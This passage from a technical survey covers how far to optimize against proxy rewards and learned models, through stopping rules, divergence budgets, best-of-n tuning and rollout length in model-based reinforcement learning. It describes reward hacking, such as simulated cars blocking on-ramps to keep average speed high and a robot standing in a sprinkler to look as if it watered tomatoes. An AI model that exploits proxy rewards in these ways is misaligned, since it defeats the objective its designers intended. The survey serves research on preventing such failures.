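The stopping rule assumes that the team can measure the steps accurately. The team has to know the occupancy measure before and after each step, and in a large environment it would have to estimate both from simulated trajectories, which takes a lot of computation and introduces noise. Because the rule divides one small difference by another, that noise could make a harmful step look safe. Calculating the exact projection requires inverting a matrix with a row for every state, which takes too much computation when there are many states. Steepest ascent was also impractical in the main experiments, so Karwowski and colleagues approximated its path. For a language model,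 each possible text so far is a different state, so the occupancy measure η would have too many entries to list.

### Where the angle could come from

In the experiments, the researchers knew θ because they had made both rewards. They suggest that a team could otherwise estimate it from the amount of data used to train a learned reward, or from costly checks of the true objective, such as expert judgements.

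Estimating the proxy's error from checks requires first removing differences between the rewards that don't change how they rank policies. In tasks with many steps, these include bonuses that later penalties cancel. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that ignore such differences, and the projected angle is closely related to these distances. One version needs only estimates of the return a fixed policy would earn from each state, so it can also be calculated in continuous environments. The paper proves that a small distance limits how much true return can be lost by optimizing the wrong reward.

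But a small angle is a strong assumption, because the angle counts every state and action equally. Most strings a language model could produce are gibberish, so the angle between two rewards for its answers would mainly reflect how they score gibberish. Another reader of the LessWrong summary objected that proxies typically fail by working under familiar conditions and breaking down completely elsewhere, rather than by being only approximately right everywhere. A co-author replied that rewards which seem close on familiar behaviour may indeed be far apart by the paper's measure, and that the results are mainly useful where a team can estimate the distance during training.

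*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the angle with the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In one of its simulations, self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

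They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's, and it is infinite if the new policy visits any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The bound is positive when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). If r is the cosine of an angle θ, this is the earlier condition that cos α must exceed sin θ, except that each state-action pair is weighted by how often the reference policy visits it.

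The bound compares the policy with the reference policy, not the previous step, so it protects against ending up worse than at the start but not against losing earlier gains. In the example with 1,000 answers, the bound stays positive until only about five are left. By then the average true value has dropped from 0.95 to 0.67, still above the initial 0.50.

The correlation r under the reference policy is easier to estimate than the angle, because a team can have experts score a random sample of that policy's outputs. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) propose this method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval for r to be safe.

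This method can fail when the proxy's errors are rare. In the 1,000-answer example, a sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of missing the worthless answer. If it does, the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on the sample, the estimated angle is zero, and the stopping rule doesn't stop the policy before it reaches the worthless answer. The confidence interval doesn't help, because the standard formula gives it zero width when the sample correlation is exactly 1. If the sample did include the worthless answer, the estimated angle would be roughly 20°, and the rule would stop with nearly half the answers left, at an average true value of 0.83.

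### Optimizing the worst case directly

The stopping rule only chooses among the policies on one path. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case return among all possible policies. The objective is the component of the occupancy measure along the proxy, minus tan θ times the size of the component perpendicular to it. Liu and colleagues derive the same trade-off for correlated proxies, again weighting states and actions by how often the reference policy visits them. They also train policies with it, and their results show what happens when the assumed bound is wrong.

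One of Liu and colleagues' tests is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The reference policy gets a true reward of 5.96. Training with an assumed correlation of 0.4 raised this to 8.24, but assuming 0.9 cut it to 0.37, as expected when the proxy is trusted too much. Assuming 0.1 cut it to 0.13. Excessive caution alone can't explain the failure at low values, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because the reference policy has a worst-case return of exactly zero under their normalization. Training that optimized the worst case properly could have stayed at the reference policy, but the policy it found had a worst-case return of −1.34.

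In their main results too, the policies trained on the general worst-case objective had worst-case returns below zero in all five environments. Most of these policies improved on the reference policy's true reward, but the theory did not guarantee it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalty using the true reward, which a team would not normally have during training.

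A team that can collect some information about the true reward could use the rule to decide when to collect it. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that optimizes the proxy until the rule would stop, then obtains a better proxy with a smaller bound on the angle and continues. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the bounds are always valid and shrink to zero, but they did not test it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a different way to improve the proxy, using preference data to correct a human-specified reward. In a simulated pandemic, this took less data than learning a reward from scratch.

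## How much optimization does a reward model's training data support?

The angle between proxy and true reward is hard to estimate, but a team knows how many comparisons it used to train its reward model. More comparisons should make the proxy more accurate, and so allow more optimization before the true reward stops improving. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple formula for its effect. Using a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues derive a divergence budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

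### A budget from the number of comparisons

The model has a large pool of answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each answer is usable with probability p, regardless of its true reward. The training data consist of M comparisons, each showing which of two answers has the higher true reward. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. The reference policy chooses among the usable answers without knowing their rewards, so its average true reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

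The average true gain is then at most

σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K is the ceiling derived earlier, the smallest value of K/t + tσ²/2 over all positive t. The part with M limits what the comparisons can reveal, and its proof has four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average.
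2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are usable for a given prompt, and the policy cannot gain more than the best of them would. Call this best gain Z, and set it to zero if no usable compared answer beats μ.
3. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(r − μ)) over the usable compared answers, where r is an answer's true reward. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so e^(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
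4. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore shows that Z averages at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Increasing the divergence beyond log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows like log(pM). The table shows the result for an assumed p of 0.01.

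| Comparisons (M) | Budget in nats | Equivalent n in best-of-n | Ceiling on true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | about 165 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | about 1,600 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | about 16,000 | 4.2σ |

A hundredfold increase in data roughly doubles the budget but raises the ceiling by less than half. The equivalent n is about 5.4pM, so it grows in proportion to both the data and p. A team that overestimates p by a factor of ten will therefore set n ten times too high.

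### How much a real dataset supports

The formula is an upper limit for any dataset of a given size, and a particular dataset may support much less. Aouad and colleagues prove that one design achieves the same kind of growth. It compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has about 775 answers, and if p is 0.01, about eight of them are usable for a typical prompt. Choosing the best of eight takes about 2 nats and gains about 1.4σ, far below the limits of 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about n = 20, so even with well-chosen comparisons, the theory leaves a range for n from about 20 to 16,000. With 3,000 comparisons, the set has about 77 answers, fewer than one of which is usable on average, and the guarantee no longer applies.

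To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers from a fixed policy for each of 128 new prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

This peak score grew slowly, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, a + b√(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results barely distinguish the two best fits. For the larger proxies, the predicted curve fitted better than the alternatives by a small but statistically significant margin. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the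 comparisons, although log M then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

The experiment supports the predicted growth in the peak's height, but a stopping rule depends on the peak's position. The researchers found the best n for each proxy by consulting the gold model, which a team without ground truth could not do. They also did not measure p, and the free coefficients a and b absorb its effect. They describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. In the experiment, the entire gain came from generalization, because the training comparisons included neither the test prompts nor their answers. If rewards were independent, as the theoretical model assumes, the training data would have given the proxy no information about those answers.

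The formula may be more useful for adjusting a budget that a team has already found by measuring true performance. If the team then collects ten times as much data, p cancels out, and the upper limit suggests multiplying n by ten, while the complete-ranking design suggests multiplying it by about three. Aouad and colleagues did not test this use.

### Why exceeding the budget can do harm

In Aouad and colleagues' model, exceeding the budget wastes effort but does not lower the average true reward, although they warn that too large a budget risks overoptimization. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so the average true gain always equals the average proxy gain, and both eventually level off.

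In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an answer chosen at random is as good on average as the reference policy's answers, so optimizing an uninformative proxy does no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar model in which it can do harm. An agent chooses among policies that lead to different outcomes, nearly all of them much worse than the present state of affairs. A policy that uses no information about its environment is useless but fairly safe, like an untrained robot that falls over. A very capable agent that maximizes an uninformative proxy can bring about an essentially arbitrary outcome, which is likely to be terrible.

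Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy must contain at least D/q bits of information about the true reward to be safe for such an agent. q is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The probability of "yes" is the lowest acceptable reward in the first distribution, and roughly the reward expected from maximizing an uninformative proxy in the second. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that requires at least 2.3 million comparisons.

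The size of this requirement depends on assuming that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value, where q is now the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that q could remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But a judgement such as "a blackout is bad" covers a vast number of outcomes that an agent could reach in many ways. If q were one half, the requirement would be fewer than 5 bits by the same calculation.

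Their result in favour of limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive amount of optimization will beat the best uninformed policy on average. The only condition is that the policies that tie for best when the designer has no information sometimes differ in true performance. Marklund and colleagues list early stopping and staying close to a base policy as practical ways to limit optimization. The theorem proves that a beneficial amount of optimization exists, but doesn't show how to find it.

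### Setting n from labelled outputs

A team that can obtain some true scores can estimate the best n directly. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an output at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward stops changing with n where

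∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune solves this numerically and rounds n to a whole number.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. On a scale where the best output scores 1, a single draw averages 0.19, best-of-12 averages 0.68 and best-of-100 averages 0.27. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but under its conditions true performance eventually declines with n if r(u) is falling as u approaches 1, and eventually improves if r(u) is still rising there.

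They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model. The rise and fall in true performance was more apparent with less data, as a data-dependent budget would suggest. But with some proxies true performance fell from the start, and with others it dipped and then recovered at large n, in one case with 80,000 noisy comparisons. HedgeTune's equation also holds at the bottom of a dip, so a team using it has to check that the solution is a peak.

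The calibration requires true scores for outputs near the top of the proxy's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-64 makes about half its selections from the top 1% of outputs. A random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs would contain only about ten from that top 1%. Because proxy scores are easy to compute, a team could score many outputs and label mainly the highest-scoring ones, as long as it weights each label correctly. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or an AI judge for the true scores, but this would replace the ground truth with a second proxy.

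Gui and colleagues use labelled answers to decide whether to cap n. They split the data in two and check, in one half, whether the proxy's four highest-ranked answers to each prompt are correct less often than average. If so, they choose a cap using that half and measure its benefit on the other. They applied this method to public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and many reward models. Performance rarely fell at high n, and only in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as their top-four measure did.

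A set of answers cannot show what happens when n exceeds the number of answers in it. A defect that occurs once in 1,000 answers, like the worthless answer in the earlier example, would barely affect a curve that ends at n = 32.

### Setting n without labels

For questions with definite answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a rule that uses only the proxy's scores. They model the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best correct one at about

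n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The rule fits two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. This assumption replaces the ground truth, and it fails on questions where the proxy scores a common mistake above the correct answer. The estimate of n* is also very sensitive to the fit. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 260 when the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Yano and colleagues define n* as the point where wrong answers catch up with correct ones, not as the n with the highest accuracy, so accuracy can start to fall well before n*.

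### Best-of-n in robot control

Best-of-n can also select a robot's actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Every few control steps, the model proposed n short sequences of actions, and a simulator predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers gave this simulator one of three faults: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. The robot carried out the chosen actions in an accurate simulator.

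Across 60 tasks and all three faults, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate scoring simulator, the share reached 49.8%. The faults therefore removed about half the benefit without causing an overall decline. Some groups of tasks did get worse, including one in which safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. But Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, and the average proxy score in that group also fell, so it is not a clear case of overoptimization.

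They also tried soft selection with n kept at 75, which picks each candidate with a probability that grows exponentially with its score instead of always taking the highest. Safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with the position errors. Each figure comes from 600 trials, so a difference between two of them has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points if the trials are independent. The best degree of softness differed between the three faults, and the researchers identified it from the same trials they used to measure the improvement.

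## How far ahead should a policy be trained in a learned dynamics model?

A team training a policy in a learned dynamics model can limit the length of each simulated trajectory, or rollout, as well as the number of policy updates. The best length depends on how quickly the model's errors build up and on how the training method estimates rewards after the cut-off.

### How prediction errors compound

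Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. After the first mistake, the policy is practising in a situation that the real environment would not have produced. The error rate there may be well above 1%, because the recorded data contain few such situations.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) bounds how much this can reduce the return. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The model error ε_m is the average distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state and reward, over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy shift ε_π is the distance between the new policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's, in the state where they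 differ most.

With each step, the simulated and real distributions of states can move apart by at most a fixed amount, so the gap grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Adding up the effect on discounted rewards gives, for full-length rollouts,

true return ≥ model return − [2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)].

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. The main term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 1% and no policy shift, the possible loss is 198·r_max. The highest possible return is only 100·r_max, so the guarantee is too weak to use.

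### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. It has four steps:

1. Train seven neural networks on all the real transitions recorded so far. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy, and record the result.
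3. Pick 400 recorded states at random and simulate k steps of the current policy from each, choosing one of the networks at random for every step.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated data.

Steps 2 to 4 run 1,000 times before the next round of network training. The simulated trajectories are called branched rollouts because each one starts from a recorded real state. These states come from every stage of a task, so short branches can together cover a task that lasts 1,000 steps.

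The policy must also account for what happens after a branch ends. MBPO therefore learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, MBPO moves the estimate for s towards r + γ × (the estimate for s′). It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. MBPO makes these updates with soft actor-critic (SAC), which is a natural comparison because it can also learn from real data alone.

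### Why one bound rules out the model and another does not

Janner and colleagues also bound the gap between the true return and the return under branched rollouts. The gap is at most 2·r_max times a sum that depends on k. In their first version, Theorem 4.2, the sum simplifies to

γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ).

The first term is the error from starting in states that an older policy reached. It shrinks as k grows, because more of the trajectory then follows the new policy. The last term is the accumulated model error. Adding one step to the rollout lowers the first term by γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ), which is never more than ε_π/(1 − γ), but raises the last term by at least 2ε_π/(1 − γ). Every extra step therefore makes the bound worse, so the best k is zero, which means not using the model.

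The 2ε_π in the last term rules out using the model because it allows for the model's error to grow by two units for every unit of policy shift. To find the actual growth rate, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, continued to optimize the policy, and measured the model's error on each later version of the policy without retraining the model. The error grew with the policy shift, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

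Theorem 4.3 therefore uses ε_m′, the model's error under the new policy, in place of ε_m + 2ε_π. The sum simplifies to

γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m′/(1 − γ).

One more step now improves the bound as long as γ^k is greater than ε_m′/ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best k is 11 if that ratio is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.5 and 230 if it is 0.1. If the ratio is 1 or more, the best k is still zero.

A team cannot measure ε_m′ before running the new policy in the real environment. Janner and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the error grows linearly with the policy shift ε_π, so that ε_m′ is ε_m plus ε_π times the measured slope. This estimate justifies using the model only if the slope is below 1. The bound is also still very loose. With a policy shift of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.5, raising k from 0 to 69 reduces the maximum loss it allows from 2,000·r_max to about 1,690·r_max, but the highest possible return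 is 100·r_max. The theorem shows why a moderate k could be best, but in practice Janner and colleagues set k by experiment.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, raise two objections to Theorem 4.3. The first is that it favours very long rollouts when the model is almost perfect, even though errors accumulate with length. Their own bound always favours short rollouts. But favouring long rollouts is reasonable when the model is perfect, because there are no errors to accumulate and the rollout shows exactly where the new policy would lead.

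Their other, more serious objection is that the theorem covers environments with random transitions, while MBPO's test environments were deterministic. A deterministic environment gives all the probability to a single next state. A model that predicts a slightly different state, or spreads its prediction over a normal distribution, is therefore at the maximum total variation distance of 1 from the environment, however close its prediction. The ratio ε_m′/ε_π then cannot fall below 1, so the theorem gives k = 0 after all.

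### Rollout length on Hopper

Janner and colleagues compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule used one-step rollouts for the first 20,000 real steps, then gradually lengthened them to 15 steps by step 100,000. Using one-step rollouts throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, even though the researchers judged the model accurate enough at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Of the six test tasks, three used one-step rollouts throughout, and the other three used schedules that grew to 15 or 25 steps.

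The simulated data did make a difference. SAC without a model learned only slightly faster than usual when given a similarly high number of updates per real step. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what SAC achieved in 3 million.

MBPO also showed little sign of overoptimization. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short rollouts may not be the only reason. MBPO keeps running the current policy in the real environment and retraining the model on the results, so a policy that exploits a prediction error soon produces data that correct the error.

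### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A fixed k treats all starting states alike, although a model is usually more accurate near its training data than elsewhere. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, end each rollout separately instead. Their algorithm, MACURA, is a modified MBPO that measures how much the networks' predictions disagree at each step and stops the rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold. (Kurutach and colleagues use an ensemble of models differently, to decide when to stop updating the policy.)

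MACURA sets the threshold from the networks' disagreement on the first step of each rollout, which starts from a real state. It takes the 95th percentile of this disagreement in each round of rollouts, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies by a tuning factor ξ. Small errors add up even where the networks agree, so MACURA also caps every rollout at 10 steps.

The theory behind MACURA guarantees a limited loss only while the simulated trajectory and the one the same policy would have produced in reality both stay in the region where the model is accurate. The algorithm checks only the simulated trajectory, because the other can't be observed. It also uses disagreement between networks as a measure of error, but networks trained on similar data can agree on the same wrong prediction.

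On most of the standard simulated robots, MACURA learned faster and reached better final performance than MBPO, even though MBPO's rollout schedules had been tuned for each task. Some of that advantage came from the random noise that MACURA, unlike MBPO, added to its real actions for exploration. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on a humanoid robot.

On the humanoid, a high tuning factor ξ led to exploitation of the model's errors, as expected, but a very low ξ also destabilized learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the strict threshold left too narrow a range of simulated data and that the value function overfitted to it. Holding the threshold constant didn't work either. MACURA's threshold starts high, when rough predictions are good enough to improve a poor policy, and falls as further improvement requires more precise ones.

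Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a similar rule to train the dynamics model itself. Their model learns by predicting up to 32 steps ahead from its own outputs, stopping early if the network's five output heads disagree too much. For a four-legged robot, this required 72% fewer predicted steps than always going to 32, and the error on 160-step forecasts fell from 0.429 to 0.389.

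Ordinary validation works for this kind of training because the recorded trajectories contain the correct outcome for every prediction, and no policy is being trained to exploit the model's errors. The method takes less compute and sometimes produces a better model, but a team still has to decide how far ahead to train a policy in it.

### The value estimate at the cut-off

Shorter rollouts reduce the effect of model errors, but they make the policy more dependent on the value function, which has to account for everything after the cut-off. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this dependence can be the larger problem. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data. In one test, they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left everything else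 unchanged. The existing methods they examined failed completely in most environments, although performance should have improved if model errors had been the main obstacle.

For example, suppose the recorded data cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, and each rollout consists of two steps of one position each. A rollout from position 10 can pass through 11 and end at 12. The algorithm then uses its value estimate for 12 to update the estimate for 11, and the estimate for 11 to update the one for 10. But no rollout continues from 12, so nothing corrects the estimate there. If that estimate starts at 100 when the true value is zero, the estimates for 11 and 10 rise to about 99 and 98, and the policy learns to head for 12. Because a neural network tends to give similar values to similar positions, these increases can also raise the estimate for 12, which then raises the other two again.

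Sims and colleagues call position 12 an edge-of-reach state because some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it sooner. On a benchmark task with a walking robot, the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them. Errors in the model's rewards could not explain this growth, because the rewards in the simulated data stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. In a simple test environment, correcting the value estimates only for edge-of-reach states solved the problem.

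Earlier offline methods worked with short rollouts because they subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain. Sims and colleagues argue that this penalty helped mainly by counteracting the inflated values, not by avoiding model errors as its designers intended. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and the values explode. Their method, RAVL, makes the value estimates themselves more pessimistic and still works when the model is perfect.

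MBPO is less exposed to this problem because its pool of starting states keeps growing. If the policy learns to head for position 12, it soon gets there in the real environment. Position 12 then becomes a starting state, and later rollouts correct its value.

### The case for long rollouts

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) respond to the same problem with much longer rollouts. They want to avoid penalties because a penalty can confine the policy to what the data cover, even when better actions lie outside. Without a penalty, they need another way to control the value estimates.

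For a rollout of k steps, the estimated value of the starting state is the sum of the simulated rewards plus γ^k times the value at the cut-off. A longer rollout reduces the weight on the value at the cut-off but adds steps at which the model can be wrong. The table shows both effects for γ = 0.99 and two invented error rates.

| Rollout length | Weight of the value at the cut-off | Chance of a mistake at 1% per step | Chance of a mistake at 0.1% per step |
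|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 86% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| 200 | 13% | 87% | 18% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 99% | 40% |

If the model makes an error on 1% of steps, a rollout long enough to make the final value estimate unimportant will almost certainly contain a mistake. At 0.1%, a 200-step rollout keeps both the chance of a mistake and the influence of the value estimate fairly small.

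Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and ends a rollout when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. The only other limit on a rollout is the length of the task. The networks also use layer normalization, which rescales their internal signals and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In one test without it, the predicted states grew out of control after about 10 steps. Layer normalization prevents such runaway predictions, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

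In 21 of the 23 tasks that last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Stricter thresholds made the policies worse. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the disagreement on recorded data, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets, and the value estimates were far too high. One recorded step in ten exceeds this threshold, so a rollout through similar states would last only about ten steps.

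| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement on recorded data | Average score, 12 D4RL locomotion datasets | Average score, 9 NeoRL locomotion datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100th (the maximum) | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9th | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99th | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90th | 22.5 | 16.7 |

The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts because Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset with the threshold at its maximum, then kept those settings when they tried stricter thresholds. They tuned these settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in offline research but impossible for a team without access to the true objective.

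Long rollouts also do not outperform the best methods that use penalties or other forms of caution. NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The best competing method had a higher average score in all four groups of tasks, including D4RL locomotion (83.6 to 80.1) and maze navigation (64.9 to 28.8). NEUBAY was weakest where the data covered a narrow range of behaviour. On one Hopper dataset, adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

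The findings of Ni and colleagues are compatible with those from MBPO. Short rollouts can work if fresh data or pessimism limits errors in the value estimates. Long rollouts can work without either, but only if the model is accurate over hundreds of steps and each rollout ends when it reaches states where the model is inaccurate.

### When one step is already too far

Even a one-step rollout, which worked well on Hopper and leaves no time for errors to compound, can prevent a policy from learning anything. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested one-step MBPO on two sets of tasks that use the same physics engine. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection that includes Hopper and Ant, it learned faster than SAC. With identical settings, it never improved on a random policy on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, although SAC made progress on all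 six without any model-generated data.

Model error is part of the explanation. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil expressed the error in the predicted next state and reward as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. This error settled well below 25% on all the Gym tasks, but above 25% on the six failed tasks and above 100% on the hopper tasks among them. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of exactly 100%. The researchers measured these errors on the recorded data, so errors in new situations could be larger.

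They also tried remedies for overestimated values, for networks that lose the ability to learn, and for inaccurate models, but none closed the gap consistently, and they conclude that it is fundamental. That may be true of MBPO, but they acknowledge that DreamerV3, which also trains policies on simulated experience, learns the Control Suite tasks very efficiently.

A more recent method, *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026), also does well on the Control Suite, where it outperformed strong model-based and model-free methods. Its networks can represent several distinct outcomes of the same action, such as a foot gripping or slipping, where MBPO's normal distribution would tend to predict something in between. WIMLE weights each simulated step by 1/(σ + 1) when training the value function, where σ measures how much the predictions vary. Uncertain steps therefore count for less,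 but WIMLE doesn't cut uncertain rollouts short.

On the humanoid running task, one of the hardest in the suite, performance improved when the rollout length increased from one step to four, and again from four to six. Eight steps did about as well as six. When Aghabozorgi and colleagues set all the weights to 1, the policy learned more slowly, and early in training it could fall behind a version that used no model. The weights reduce the harm from rollouts that are too long, but Aghabozorgi and colleagues still chose the length for each task by experiment.

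### Longer rollouts for robot arms

In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that longer rollouts also helped robot arms with multi-stage tasks. In their method, a pretrained vision-language-action model proposes 50 actions, and a small trainable policy corrects them five at a time inside a learned dynamics model. Performance improved as rollouts lengthened from 10 to 25 to 50 steps. With 50 steps, the success rate on the longest set of simulated tasks was 71.2%, up from 52.0% for the pretrained model alone.

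In these rollouts, the dynamics model predicts the result of five actions at once, so a 50-step rollout needs only ten consecutive predictions. Longer rollouts also make it more likely that the policy earns a reward. It earns one only when a learned detector judges the task complete, so a rollout that ends too early often contains no reward.

Tang and colleagues avoid inflated values at the cut-off by counting all reward after it as zero, but this undervalues some states. A state from which the robot would succeed one step after the cut-off looks worthless in that rollout. To reduce this problem, they start most rollouts near the end of the task at first, where success is within reach, and gradually move the starting points earlier. They did not test rollouts longer than 50 steps, the number of actions the pretrained model outputs at a time, so the length at which model errors would outweigh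 the benefit is unknown.

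## How many gradient steps should be taken against a learned surrogate of a design's quality?

A design problem has no simulated trajectory to cut short, so a team mainly limits the number of optimization steps. In offline model-based optimization, the team has a fixed set of measured designs, such as DNA sequences and how strongly each binds a protein, and can't measure more until it has chosen its candidates. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual method. The team fits a surrogate f to the measurements by minimizing squared error, starts from a good measured design x, and repeats the update

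x ← x + η∇f(x)

Gradient ascent on the surrogate f updates the design x T times. Each update moves x along the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the surrogate's prediction rises fastest, and the step size η scales how far it moves. The design after step T is the candidate.

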